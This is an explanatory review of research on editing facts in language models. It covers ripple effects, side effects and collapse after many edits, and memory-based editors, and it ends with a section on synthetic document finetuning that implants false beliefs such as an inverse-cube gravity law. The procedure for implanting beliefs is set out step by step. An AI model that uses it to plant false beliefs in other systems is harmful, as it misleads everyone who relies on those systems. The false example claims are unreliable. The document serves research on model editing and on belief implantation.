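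Shi therefore separately scored the questions that require combining the new object with something the model already knew, such as the river in the tower's new city. Finetuning scored 30% on these questions and CaKE scored 27%. The unedited model had scored 54% on the same chains with their original facts. The high overall scores mostly reflect better recall of the edited fact, and the practice questions did not improve answers about its further consequences.

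### Facts that share weights

One proposed explanation is that an edit spreads to another fact only if the two depend on the same weights. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* tests this with a measure called GradSim. For a question *q* with answer *a*, the gradient of the answer's probability shows which changes to the weights θ would make that answer more likely. GradSim is the cosine of the angle between the gradients for the edited fact *x* and a related fact *y*:

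$$\text{GradSim}(x, y) = \cos\left(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y)\right)$$

If GradSim is high for the tower's city and country, a small update that makes "Paris" less likely will also make "France" less likely. If GradSim is near zero, the update will hardly change the probability of "France".

In tests of ROME and MEMIT on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B, the correlation between GradSim and how successfully edits spread reached 0.85. There was no significant correlation for facts that should stay the same. The data fell into two clusters, which probably correspond to successful and unsuccessful edits, so the correlation may partly reflect the gap between the clusters. By the paper's own account, the results do not show that similar gradients cause an edit to spread.

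However, edits to shared weights do not spread to other statements according to logic. After an edit made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the statement and its negation were very similar, so the edit made the same answer more likely for both. The edited models also tended to answer "Syria" when asked what language DiCaprio speaks. But an edit made in English barely changed the answer to the same question in Chinese, and the gradients for the two versions were almost unrelated.

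GradSim is also better at explaining why a model stops giving an old answer than why it starts giving a new one. An update that makes "France" less likely as the tower's country does not particularly favor "Italy" as the replacement. This fits Cohen and colleagues' finding that most wrong answers were not the old ones.

Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, instead use overlap in the model's internal representations to predict where an edit will spread. Their measure improved the rank correlation with actual changes by an average of 62.2% over the baselines and ran 2.74 times as fast. They use it to predict unintended changes, though, and overlap alone doesn't distinguish warranted changes from unwarranted ones.

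### Editing the consequences along with the fact

If a model does not draw the consequences of an edit, an editor can write those consequences into the model too. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called JNO. For each edit, JNO first lists related facts that should change and nearby facts that should stay the same. It then plans all the changes together before altering any weights.

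The method uses the key–value picture behind ROME. Each fact *i* that should change has a key *k*, a current value *Wk* and a planned new value *v*. JNO chooses the new values to minimise

$$\sum_i -\log P(o_i^* \mid v_i) + \alpha \sum_i (1 + d_i)\lVert v_i - Wk_i \rVert^2 + \beta \sum_{i<j} s_{ij}\lVert v_i - v_j \rVert^2$$

The first term makes each value produce the right new answer. The second term penalizes large shifts, especially for a fact whose key points in nearly the same direction as that of a fact to be preserved, which makes *d* large. The third term penalizes very different values for facts with similar keys, which have a large *s*. A matrix turns similar keys into similar values, so making their values very different would take a large and disruptive update. The constants α and β set the balance between the terms.

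Before making an edit, JNO checks that the planned values still produce the right answers. It rejects the edit if the main fact or more than one related fact fails this check. On RippleEdits, it rejected 3.7% of the edits to Llama-3-8B.

| Llama-3-8B on RippleEdits | Target | Logical generalisation | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 99.2% | 60.5% | 55.7% |
| JNO without refusals | 98.9% | 66.4% | 66.5% |
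| JNO | 96.2% | 72.1% | 72.4% |

However, the success rate on the target is about three percentage points lower, mostly because the refusals count as failures. Without the penalty in the last term of the formula, the score for logical generalisation fell to 61.2%, and without the penalty in the middle term, the score for relation specificity fell to 56.1%.

These scores are much higher than Park and Jo's, but the two tests measure different things. Huang and colleagues gave every method, including AlphaEdit, the related facts to edit as well, so a right answer may mean that the editing method inserted the consequence, not that the model inferred it. This approach also requires someone to list the consequences correctly. In a sample of 200 RippleEdits edits, 92.5% of the lists passed an audit, but no list could cover every consequence of an edit such as moving the Eiffel Tower.

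### Facts that a model can state but not use

Another explanation is that the model identifies the tower's city too late to look up the river. To answer the question without writing out any steps, it has to find the city and then the river in one pass through its layers. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) found that models solve the second step in later layers, after they have found the intermediate answer. The remaining layers may not contain the fact needed for that step. For up to 66% of the wrong answers, the researchers could find an activation in a later layer that corrected the answer when copied back to an earlier one, where more layers could use it.

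A weight edit can therefore be at the wrong layer for some questions. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ROME edits at different layers of GPT-J. When the edited fact was the first step of a two-step question, accuracy was 28.3% with an edit at layer 5 and 3.3% at layer 20. When it was the second step, accuracy was 3.9% at layer 5 and 10.0% at layer 20.

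They then wrote the same fact into six layers. Average accuracy rose from 16.1% to 31.6%, but the whole gain came from questions in which the edited fact was the second step. The model's writing also became repetitive, and its score on prompts about neighbouring subjects fell from 76.3% to 17.0% because it used the new fact in many prompts where it didn't belong.

Shi found a different fault in finetuned models. The bridge in a two-step question is the intermediate answer, which in the question about the river is the tower's city. After finetuning, Shi's models stated the new fact 97% to 100% of the time, but their internal representations of the words that refer to the bridge often still encoded the old object.

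To show this, Shi recorded the original model's activations at the end of a neutral sentence about the new object, which for the tower edit would be "This is about Rome". Shi then compared them with the activations at a phrase like "the city of the Eiffel Tower" in the test question. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B, the phrase's activations were closer to those for the new object than to those for the old one in 23% of questions before the edit, and in only 38% after finetuning.

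Replacing the activations at the bridge with those for the new object raised finetuned models' accuracy on fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions from 21–28% to about 55%. Substituting activations for the old object or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The second step of the reasoning therefore still worked, but it was starting from the wrong city.

### LEGIBLE

Shi's method, LEGIBLE, adds two terms to ordinary finetuning. The reading loss makes a description of the bridge look, inside the model, like the new object:

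$$L_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h_t(d(s)) - e_t(o^*) \rVert^2}{\lVert e_t(o^*) \rVert^2}$$

Here *d*(*s*) is a description such as "the city of the Eiffel Tower", and *h* gives the edited model's activations at the description's last token in layer *t*. The target *e* is the original model's activations for "Rome" in the neutral sentence, also in layer *t*. The method sets *t* to the layer where the second step finishes reading the bridge (layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B).

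The other term keeps the same relation fixed for a few other subjects *s′*, such as the city of Big Ben. Writing *h*⁰ for the original model's activations, it averages over the set *S′* of these subjects:

$$L_{\text{keep}} = \frac{1}{|S'|}\sum_{s' \in S'} \frac{\lVert h_t(d(s')) - h_t^0(d(s')) \rVert^2}{\lVert h_t^0(d(s')) \rVert^2}$$

The full objective adds both to the usual finetuning loss, with a weight *w* that Shi set to 3:

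$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + w\,(L_{\text{read}} + L_{\text{keep}})$$

The training text contains no two-step questions or consequences of the edit. The table shows accuracy on 213 questions that require combining the edit with a fact the model had already learned about the new object.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model, original facts | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| Finetuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
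| CaKE | 27% | 34% | 31% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 62% | 63% |

The models used the new facts more often than they had used the old ones. LEGIBLE also scored 63%, 49% and 56% on RippleEdits' Compositionality I, about twice CaKE's scores. Accuracy was just as high on the three-quarters of questions whose phrase for the bridge did not appear in the training text, so the gain did not depend on training the exact wording. The pattern was the same in a model with 14 billion weights, where LEGIBLE scored 78% and CaKE scored 42%.

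Locality also improved, but on Qwen2.5-7B the edited model still kept only 66% of its right answers about other subjects of the same relation, compared with 42% after plain finetuning. AlphaEdit kept 93% or more on all three models and scored 46% to 53% on the 213 questions. But its accuracy fell to between 2% and 12% when the question described the edited subject instead of naming it, as in "the tower named after Gustave Eiffel". Its edit is tied to the subject's name, the same weakness that *But is it really in Rome* found informally in ROME.

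### Did the belief change, or only a sentence?

Suppose a finetuned model outputs that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome but also that the Seine runs through the tower's city. An atomist can say the edit changed one belief and the model failed to reason from it. A holist can say the edit changed only a sentence, not a belief, and compare the model to Mrs. T, who still said that McKinley was assassinated but could no longer say whether he was dead.

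An edited model that misses a consequence of a new fact may still believe the fact. Unedited models also fail about half of these questions, which require combining two facts, even when they know both. If every missed inference showed that a belief was absent, ordinary models would lack many of the beliefs they state most reliably. Shi used LEGIBLE to rewrite facts that Qwen2.5-7B already knew, and although this added no new information, the model's accuracy on chains of known facts rose from 75% to 89%.

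To distinguish the two readings, an experimenter could improve the model's reasoning without giving it any information about the edit. They could train it to chain facts using examples that don't involve the tower, Paris or Rome, then ask about the river again. If the model now named the Tiber and drew other consequences it had never seen in training, it would have held the edited belief all along, and the atomist's description would be right. If it chained other facts well but still named the Seine, the edit would have changed only a sentence.

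The test has to exclude some easier routes to the right answer. If the model can write out its steps, then once it has written "Rome" it can reason from its own text, as it would from a prompt. JNO and training on synthetic documents also have to be excluded, because both can put the consequences into the model directly.

Shi's results come close to this test, and for plain finetuning they support the holist's description. The finetuned models could still carry out the second step, and CaKE's practice in reasoning did not help them. In most questions, the bridge still represented the old object more closely than the new one, so the models were reasoning from the belief that the edit was supposed to replace. This is a matter of degree, though, because finetuned models answered more questions correctly when the bridge represented the new object through most of the relevant layers.

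LEGIBLE's success is easier for an atomist to explain. The method changed how the model represented one fact, and the model's answers then reflected consequences it had not been trained on. A holist can reply that a pattern of activations represents Rome only because the rest of the network connects it to the Tiber, Italy and everything else the model associates with the city. That may be true, but those connections existed before the edit. An editor who wants the model to name the Tiber only has to make "the city of the Eiffel Tower" lead to the model's existing representation of Rome, and can leave its beliefs about rivers unchanged.

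## Unintended changes caused by edits to facts

An edit can fail to update most of what follows from a new fact and still change unrelated answers. The standard locality test detects only some of these side effects. It checks a few other facts, one at a time, so it can miss errors that appear only when the edited subject is mentioned in the same text. It also doesn't check whether the model can still reason.

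### Neighbouring facts

CounterFact, the benchmark that Meng and colleagues built to test ROME, includes prompts about neighbouring subjects that don't mention the edited fact. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, added the edited statement before each of these prompts. For example, after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a prompt would be "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Louvre is in". They made one edit at a time to GPT-J and measured how often the model gave the true answer (here, Paris) a higher probability than the edit's new object (Rome).

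| GPT-J | Neighbour question alone | Edited statement first |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83% | 63% |
| Constrained finetuning of one layer | 79% | 54% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% |

The extra sentence also lowered the unedited model's score, probably because models tend to repeat words that have just appeared. But that score fell by 20 percentage points, compared with 46 for the model edited with ROME and 42 for the one edited with MEMIT.

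Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues call such edits "loud facts". After a ROME edit changed the Louvre's location to Rome in a small version of GPT-2, mentioning the Louvre made the model complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome". Words related to Rome, such as "Vatican", also became more likely. A plausible cause is that ROME makes the model's representation of the subject's name strongly favour "Rome", and the attention layers can carry that effect to any later part of the text.

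CounterFact's score compares only two answers, so it would miss the change to "Vatican". Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues therefore also compared the probabilities of every possible next word *w* before the edit (*P*) and after it (*P*\*):

$$\text{NKL} = \sum_{w} P(w)\,\log\frac{P(w)}{P^*(w)}$$

This measure is 0 if the edit changes nothing. On GPT-J, putting the edited statement first multiplied it by about 5 for ROME and 11 for MEMIT, but by only 1.6 for finetuning.

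Newer editors vary widely on the original test. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) edited a lookup memory built into a language model. The model gave the new answer on 97.0% of paraphrases and still preferred the true answer for 85.2% of neighbours, compared with 86.8% before editing. Two other editors tested in the paper, MoEEdit and UnKE, scored 63.5% and 47.5% on neighbours. The neighbour scores come from questions about neighbours alone, so even the best of them doesn't rule out loud facts.

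### Unrelated facts

Damage to more distant facts grows with the number of edits. Fang and colleagues, who developed the editor HoReN, tested AlphaEdit on LLaMA-3.1-8B using zsRE's wide-ranging unrelated questions. AlphaEdit's locality was 0.88 after 100 edits, 0.74 after 1,000, 0.65 after 2,000 and 0.03 after 5,000. AlphaEdit uses a finite sample of keys to estimate which directions to protect, so its protection is only approximate. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes that the resulting leakage accumulates over successive edits. A fixed projection also can't protect directions that later edits start to use.

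An edit can damage facts that have no relation to it that a person would recognise. In 2024, *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* looked for damage among facts whose internal representations resembled the edited fact's, instead of following links in a knowledge graph. By its measure, even the best editing method of the time severely affected 16.51% of unrelated facts. Retraining the model on the worst-affected facts reduced the intensity of these effects by 54.75%.

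CLaRE, the method that Baser and colleagues introduced in March 2026, uses the same idea to predict damage before anyone makes an edit. For each fact, it records the activations *h* at the last token of the subject's name, in the deepest of the layers that editors usually change. The score for two facts *i* and *j* is the cosine of the angle between their activations:

$$\text{CLaRE}(i, j) = \cos(h_i, h_j)$$

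Baser and colleagues tested CLaRE on 1,000 pairs, each made up of a fact to edit and a fact to leave alone, using five editing methods and three models. They measured how much each edit changed the model's output on the second fact, then compared those changes with CLaRE's ranking of the pairs. The rank correlation was between 0.70 and 0.92 for CLaRE and between 0.31 and 0.69 for GradSim, an average improvement of 62.2% relative to GradSim's score. With AlphaEdit on Llama 3, for example, the correlations on one of the two measures of change were 0.88 for CLaRE and 0.44 for GradSim.

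CLaRE needs only part of one ordinary run of the model for each fact, so Baser and colleagues could map the overlaps among 11,427 facts. Someone editing a model could use such a map to choose which facts to protect. But Baser and colleagues deliberately chose test pairs that covered a wide range of effects, which tends to produce higher correlations than a random sample would. The correlations also concern the size of a change, not whether it made an answer wrong.

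### General abilities

Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, were among the first to test edited models on tasks unrelated to the edits. They applied four editors to three models and tested the edited models on eight tasks, including arithmetic, summarising and answering questions. A single edit with KN, an early method that changes individual neurons, reduced LLaMA-1 7B's scores to nearly zero on every task. ROME degraded performance more gradually as edits accumulated. Gu and colleagues attributed the damage to overfitting, in which unnecessarily large updates fit the edited facts but harm the model's other abilities. Their remedy, RECT, kept only the parts of each update that changed the weights most relative to their original values, and it preserved over 94% of the editing performance.

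Some newer methods show no such loss on standard exams. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) trained a model on stories about the new facts and found no decline on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Performance on earlier edits fell only modestly over five successive batches of edits.

An unchanged exam score can still hide serious damage. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from*, made 1,000 successive edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a cautious form of LoRA, a type of finetuning that trains small matrices added to the original weights. The model scored 62.75% on MMLU both before and after. Anand then asked it about facts that no edit had touched and added a passage that agreed or disagreed with the model's original answer. The test measured how strongly the model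 sided with the passage:

$$M = \log P(\text{alternative answer}) - \log P(\text{remembered answer})$$

Before the edits, *M* varied widely from fact to fact, and a large positive or negative value was a fairly good sign that the model had chosen correctly. After the edits, the spread of *M* fell by 36% when the passage made a false claim. Among the quarter of decisions in which the model was most confident, the error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. Random weight changes of the same size in the same layers had almost no effect.

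Anand also gave the models three retrieved documents about each fact: one correct, one out of date and one deliberately misleading. Accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1% after the LoRA edits and to 45.4% after 1,000 MEMIT edits. Real searches rarely return such a conflicting set, so this was a stress test. The LoRA model had also become worse at predicting ordinary text, but random damage that hurt text prediction almost as much lowered accuracy on this test less, even though it cut the MMLU score to 37.25%.

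The edits changed how evidence affected the model's answers about other facts, rather than changing any particular belief. Testing those answers without giving the model evidence would not reveal this side effect.

### Collapse after many edits

Small amounts of damage can also add up to a sudden failure. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made 2,000 MEMIT edits to LLaMA3-8B in 20 rounds of 100. For the first ten rounds, the edits worked and the model's general abilities held steady. Edit success and general abilities then declined rapidly, and both had almost entirely collapsed by round 20.

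To find out why, they split each weight matrix into a sum of simple parts, a technique called singular value decomposition:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each part maps one input direction, *v*, to one output direction, *u*, with a strength given by the singular value σ. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the matrices from only the strongest parts, which together made up 5% of the total strength, the model kept about 62.6% of its original performance on language tasks. Random disturbances to the strongest parts did far more harm than equally large disturbances to the weakest ones. As the MEMIT edits accumulated, the strongest directions rotated, and by round 20 they were nearly at right angles to their original directions.

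Repeated edits can also make a model's weights larger. In *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that a sequence of ROME edits increased the total size of the numbers in GPT-2 XL's edited matrix by 317%, while MEMIT increased it by 61%. Finetuning changed it by at most 0.27%. Limiting each update to a few important dimensions preserved over 70% of the general abilities they tested.

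Zhang and colleagues' remedy, REVIVE, removes any part of an update that uses one of the strongest input or output directions. With REVIVE, MEMIT's edits to LLaMA3 still succeeded 83.45% of the time on zsRE after 10,000 edits. The rotation could have been just another symptom of the collapse, so this result is better evidence that disturbing these directions causes it.

The usual tests can miss a collapse in a model's general abilities. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits with published settings, Anand's copy of Qwen scored 27.5% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Yet its edit success was 100%, and its answers about neighbouring subjects looked normal. CounterFact's tests only compare the probabilities of two answers, so a model can pass them without being able to answer an ordinary question. Anand used only a fifth of the usual sample to estimate which directions to protect, which may have made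 this failure worse. But two of the other four combinations of model and editor also fell to the level of guessing, including Mistral-7B edited with MEMIT, although MEMIT left Qwen mostly intact.

### Representation shattering

Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) studied how an edit to one relation can distort a set of related facts in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*. They trained a two-layer transformer on facts about 2,048 numbered entities arranged in three rings, each in a different random order. Each fact stated which entity was one to four places clockwise or anticlockwise from another. The model recalled at least 93.7% of these facts in every ring and could infer relations missing from its training text. When the researchers plotted the model's activations, the entities formed a ring.

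They then used ROME to give an entity a false neighbour. To measure the distortion, they recorded the distance between the activations for every pair of entities in a matrix, *D*₀ before the edit and *D*\* afterwards:

$$R = \frac{\lVert D^* - D_0 \rVert}{\lVert D_0 \rVert}$$

This is 0 if every distance stays the same. The table gives results for one of the rings the edit did not target.

| Places between the true and false neighbour | Loss of accuracy | Distortion *R* |
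|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 points | 1.8 |
| 2 | 66.7 points | 20.8 |
| 3 | 75.5 points | 25.3 |
| 4 | 75.4 points | 27.3 |

Some changes within the edited ring are warranted, since an entity with a new first neighbour should also have a new second neighbour. But the three orders are independent, so every loss in this table is a side effect. Even correcting facts the model had learned wrongly reduced its accuracy by about 22 points on average.

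Nishi and colleagues found a milder version of this in Llama 3 8B, which represents the months of the year as a ring. They used MEMIT to make 36 false edits, such as changing the model's answer for eight months after January from September to August. The further the new answers were from the true ones, the more the edits distorted the ring and the worse the model did on a reasoning exam.

These edits were unusually hard to accommodate because they changed the answers for eight, nine and ten months later but left the other intervals alone, and no calendar is consistent with all of those answers. An edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome describes a possible world, so it need not do as much damage. The two-layer transformer also had far less room than a large model to keep its three rings apart.

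The results fit graded holism, since an entity in this world is defined only by its place among the others, and small moves left those places almost intact. An atomist can explain the results equally well by saying that the facts shared weights. On either view, the size of the factual change matters as well as the size of the update, so an editor can't make a distant move safe just by changing few weights.

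### Whether a large internal change means a large change in behaviour

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, argue that even small weight edits are risky because a model's activations vary much more in some directions than in others. They define a relative change rate for each direction *k*:

$$R_k = \frac{|c_k|}{\sigma_k / \sqrt{n}}$$

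Here *c* is how far an edit moves the activations in that direction, and σ/√*n* is their typical size in that direction across *n* inputs to the unedited model. A rate above 1 means the edit moves the activations by more than their typical size.

Suppose the activations typically vary by 10 in one direction and by 0.01 in another. A shift of 0.02 in each gives a rate of 0.002 in the first and 2 in the second. In layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest singular value was about 128 million times the smallest, a far greater contrast than in this example. Ren and colleagues found that a single edit often gave rates above 1 in many directions. If later edits shift the activations in the same direction, the rate grows in proportion to the number of edits.

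Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a high rate does not by itself imply a large change in behaviour. If later layers do not use a weak direction, the model will give the same answers even when its activations shift far along it. For ROME and MEMIT, higher rates were correlated with lower reliability and locality over a sequence of edits, with rank correlations between −0.73 and −0.96. But rates and errors both tend to rise as edits accumulate, so they would be correlated even if one did not cause the other. AlphaEdit showed no significant correlation.

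Their direct tests of behaviour are more informative. The table gives scores out of 100 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model that reasons before it answers. Another model graded its free-form answers, a stricter test than comparing two probabilities.

| Method | Edited fact, one edit | Unrelated facts, one edit | Edited facts, many edits | Unrelated facts, many edits | Consequences, many edits |
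|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 3 | 15.5 | 3 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 36 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 43 | 13.5 | 46 | 8 | 7.6 |
| GRACE | 31 | 15.5 | 38 | 15.5 | 4.0 |
| SCR | 85 | 15.5 | 90 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

A single ROME edit lowered the score on unrelated facts from 15.5 to 3, whereas one AlphaEdit edit did little damage. The weight edits also worked less often than usual, partly because the model tended to return to the old fact as it reasoned. GRACE and SCR, which do not change the original weights, did not lower the score on unrelated facts. SCR stores the edits as text and adds the relevant ones to the prompt.

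### Storing edits in a separate memory

These results support a different approach, in which an editor stores each correction outside the original weights and uses it only when a query matches. HoReN adds such a memory to one layer, in three steps:

1. **Store a key.** The editor runs the model on the edited prompt, combines the activations from the last part of the prompt into one vector, and scales it to length 1.
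2. **Store a value.** It trains a second vector that produces the new answer when added to the layer's output.
3. **Match new queries.** It turns each new prompt into a vector *q* in the same way and compares it with the stored keys. If the closest key is similar enough, the layer adds that key's value. If not, the model runs as if nobody had edited it.

To recognise the paraphrases that GRACE misses, HoReN moves each query slightly towards the stored keys that it most resembles before comparing them. If *K* is the matrix of stored keys, the adjusted query is

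$$q' = \text{norm}\big(0.9\,q + 0.1\,\text{norm}(\text{softmax}(20\,qK^{\top})\,K)\big)$$

where norm scales a vector to length 1, and softmax gives nearly all the weight to the closest keys. Suppose a match requires a cosine of at least 0.80. A paraphrase that has a cosine of 0.77 with the right key, and little similarity to any other, moves up to 0.81 and now matches. An unrelated query at 0.30 would reach 0.40 at most.

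In tests with 1,000 edits to LLaMA-3.1-8B, scaling the vectors raised generalisation from 0.07 to 0.33, and moving the queries raised it to 0.93. After 50,000 edits, reliability, generalisation and locality all stayed above 0.89. The memory grows by about 4 million numbers per 1,000 edits, so it would then be roughly 2.5% of the model's size.

Locality was lower when the test questions resembled the edits. On WikiBigEdit, where unrelated questions share subjects and relations with the edited facts, HoReN scored between 0.63 and 0.68, so it changed about a third of the answers it should have left alone. AlphaEdit did much worse, scoring between 0.17 and 0.27.

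*Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (Zhu, Wu and Shen, 2026) found the same trade-off in models that answer questions about medical images. The study compared LoRA with GRACE and BalancEdit, two editors that use separate memories. For each stored correction, BalancEdit uses one example that should match and one that shouldn't to set how close a query must be for the correction to apply. The table shows results after successive edits to a model with 34 billion weights.

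| Test | LoRA | GRACE | BalancEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the original mistake | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Corrects it on other images with the same finding | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Corrects it when other findings are also present | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Keeps right answers to other questions about the image | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Adds no errors about the patient's later scans | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

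LoRA fixed nearly all the original mistakes, but the model then got wrong 89% of the other questions about the same image that it had previously answered correctly. In another model, using LoRA to edit answers about brains and lungs also shifted the representations of hearts and abdomens, while BalancEdit barely changed them.

But two of BalancEdit's errors show that a memory can apply a correction both too rarely and too often. One edit taught the model to recognise a brain lesion, but the model missed it when the same patient's image showed a second lesion. Another edit corrected the diagnosis of a patient with lung consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces. The editor then applied that correction to a healthy scan taken three months later, and the model wrongly reported consolidation.

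Cai and colleagues' EngramEdit uses a memory that some recent models already contain. It stores a vector for each short sequence of tokens, and the model looks the vector up whenever that sequence appears. Changing the vector for a common sequence would affect many unrelated texts, so EngramEdit chooses its changes *U* to minimise

$$\lVert AU - B \rVert^2 + \sum_j \lambda_j \lVert u_j \rVert^2$$

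The matrix *A* records which sequences occur in which wordings of each fact, and *B* contains the shifts that would produce the new answers. The penalty λ is larger for short or common sequences, so most of the change goes to longer and rarer ones.

On MQuAKE's multi-step questions, EngramEdit was nearly three times as accurate as the best competing method when the model wrote out its reasoning. This may be because the model writes the subject's name as it reasons, which triggers the lookup even if the question only described the subject.

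### Whether a stored correction is a belief

Suppose a separate memory stores the correction that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The original weights still produce "Paris", so the model gives that answer whenever a question doesn't match the stored correction. With GRACE, this happens so often that the model is more like Dennett's patient repeating a sentence about a brother than someone who believes the tower is in Rome. HoReN's corrections carry over to most paraphrases, which is closer to belief. But HoReN treats every edit as independent, and Fang and colleagues leave reasoning across several edits to future work.

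An atomist might say that the model now has two beliefs about the tower and that the memory determines which one it uses. This is possible, but the new belief would be an odd one. People also forget to apply what they have learned, but someone who walks to a shop's old address can usually correct themselves once they remember that the shop has moved. A model with a lookup memory can do this only if its own reasoning happens to produce words that match the stored key.

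A more basic problem is that a memory matches questions to edits by similarity rather than relevance. A question about the best airport for visiting the tower may not look enough like the edited sentence to match, while a question about the Louvre may match when it shouldn't. Loosening the match would fix the first error but make the second more likely. BalancEdit made both kinds of error. It missed the image with a second lesion because the image wasn't similar enough, and it matched the later scan even though the edit was no longer relevant.

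SCR partly avoids this problem because it gives the model the correction as text and lets it infer the consequences. That probably explains why SCR scored 45.3 on consequences while AlphaEdit scored 7.6. SCR still has to retrieve the right text, and the model has to rely on it. Even the unedited model in Anand's test was right only 59.2% of the time when documents disagreed. If both steps worked reliably, the system would use the correction in every task where it mattered. By a behavioural definition, it would then believe that the tower is in Rome, even though the model's weights alone would still produce "Paris".

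## Implanting a belief together with its supporting context

Most editing methods insert a single fact and rely on the model to connect it with what else it has learned. Synthetic document finetuning also supplies many of those connections. An editor describes a world in which a claim is true, uses a language model to write thousands of documents that could come from that world, and trains the target model on them. Researchers use the method to study how a model behaves when it holds a particular belief, so it matters whether the model treats the claim as true.

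### From one claim to 40,000 documents

The fullest test of the method comes from Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Write a description of the world, several paragraphs long, with the claim, its background, reasons to accept it and some of its consequences.
2. Have a language model list types of document, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and then ideas for documents of each type.
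3. Have the model write the documents, which are about 500 tokens long, and then criticise and revise them.
4. Put a short tag at the start of every document, and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
5. Finetune the target model with LoRA to predict the next token of this mixture.

A full run uses 40,000 generated documents and 40,000 web pages. Generating the documents costs about $80 per claim.

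The description answers questions that an edit without context leaves open, such as whether Eiffel built his tower in Rome or someone moved it there. A guidebook, a school textbook and an engineer's report could then all be based on the same account.

### Why the training needs a tag and web pages

A model trained on the documents alone tends to bring up the claim where it doesn't belong. For example, a model trained to believe the false claim that an advisory committee voted 12–0 for Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, might mention Relyvrio when someone asks about choosing a career in healthcare policy. Every training document is about the same subject, so a bias towards that subject improves the model's predictions. Slocum and colleagues found traces of this bias in the model's activations even when it was processing unrelated web text.

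The web pages counteract it by giving the model text in which the claim would be out of place. The tag works differently. If the tag takes up the first *m* of a document's *n* tokens *w*, training minimises

$$L = -\sum_{t=m+1}^{n} \log P_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})$$

The sum leaves out the tag, so the model learns to produce the text after the tag but not the tag itself. It can then link the habit of writing about Relyvrio to the tag, which never appears in an ordinary conversation. The model still gives the false answer when a user asks about the vote, so the belief itself doesn't depend on the tag. With both measures, the models mentioned the implanted subject only somewhat more often than the original model did.

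### Twenty-four false claims

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. They sorted the claims into four grades of plausibility.

| Grade | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | 5 | President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariff plan within days |
| Events before it ends | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
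| Subtle falsehoods | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehoods | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |

The researchers compared the method with prompting and with AlphaEdit, which changes weights only in directions that have little effect on a sample of old facts. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions for each claim, and the researchers kept the most effective set. For AlphaEdit, they split the whole description into single-sentence facts and edited in all of them.

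They judged the results by belief depth, meaning whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, whether it keeps to the claim when challenged, and whether it represents the claim internally the way it represents genuine knowledge. For the first two, another model judged whether each answer fitted the false version of events or the true one, and unclear answers didn't count.

Other tests checked whether the models would use the implanted claim when writing code or doing other practical tasks, answering questions about the claim's consequences, and roughly estimating quantities it would affect. Prompting and synthetic documents both did well, except on egregious claims in the practical tasks. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often inserting one detail or consequence but not a coherent account.

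One subtle claim was that traders unconsciously favour prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. When asked whether a finance degree should include more psychology, the model trained on documents and the prompted model both recommended it and cited the invented research behind the claim. The model edited with AlphaEdit gave the usual arguments for both sides.

The three models also estimated the yearly tuition income of courses that combine psychology and finance. The model trained on documents put it at about $53 million and the other two at about $23 million. This gap is weak evidence that the belief affected the estimate, since the prompted model also mentioned the Fibonacci claim and still gave the lower figure. Although the documents were all in English, the model trained on them gave the false answers just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

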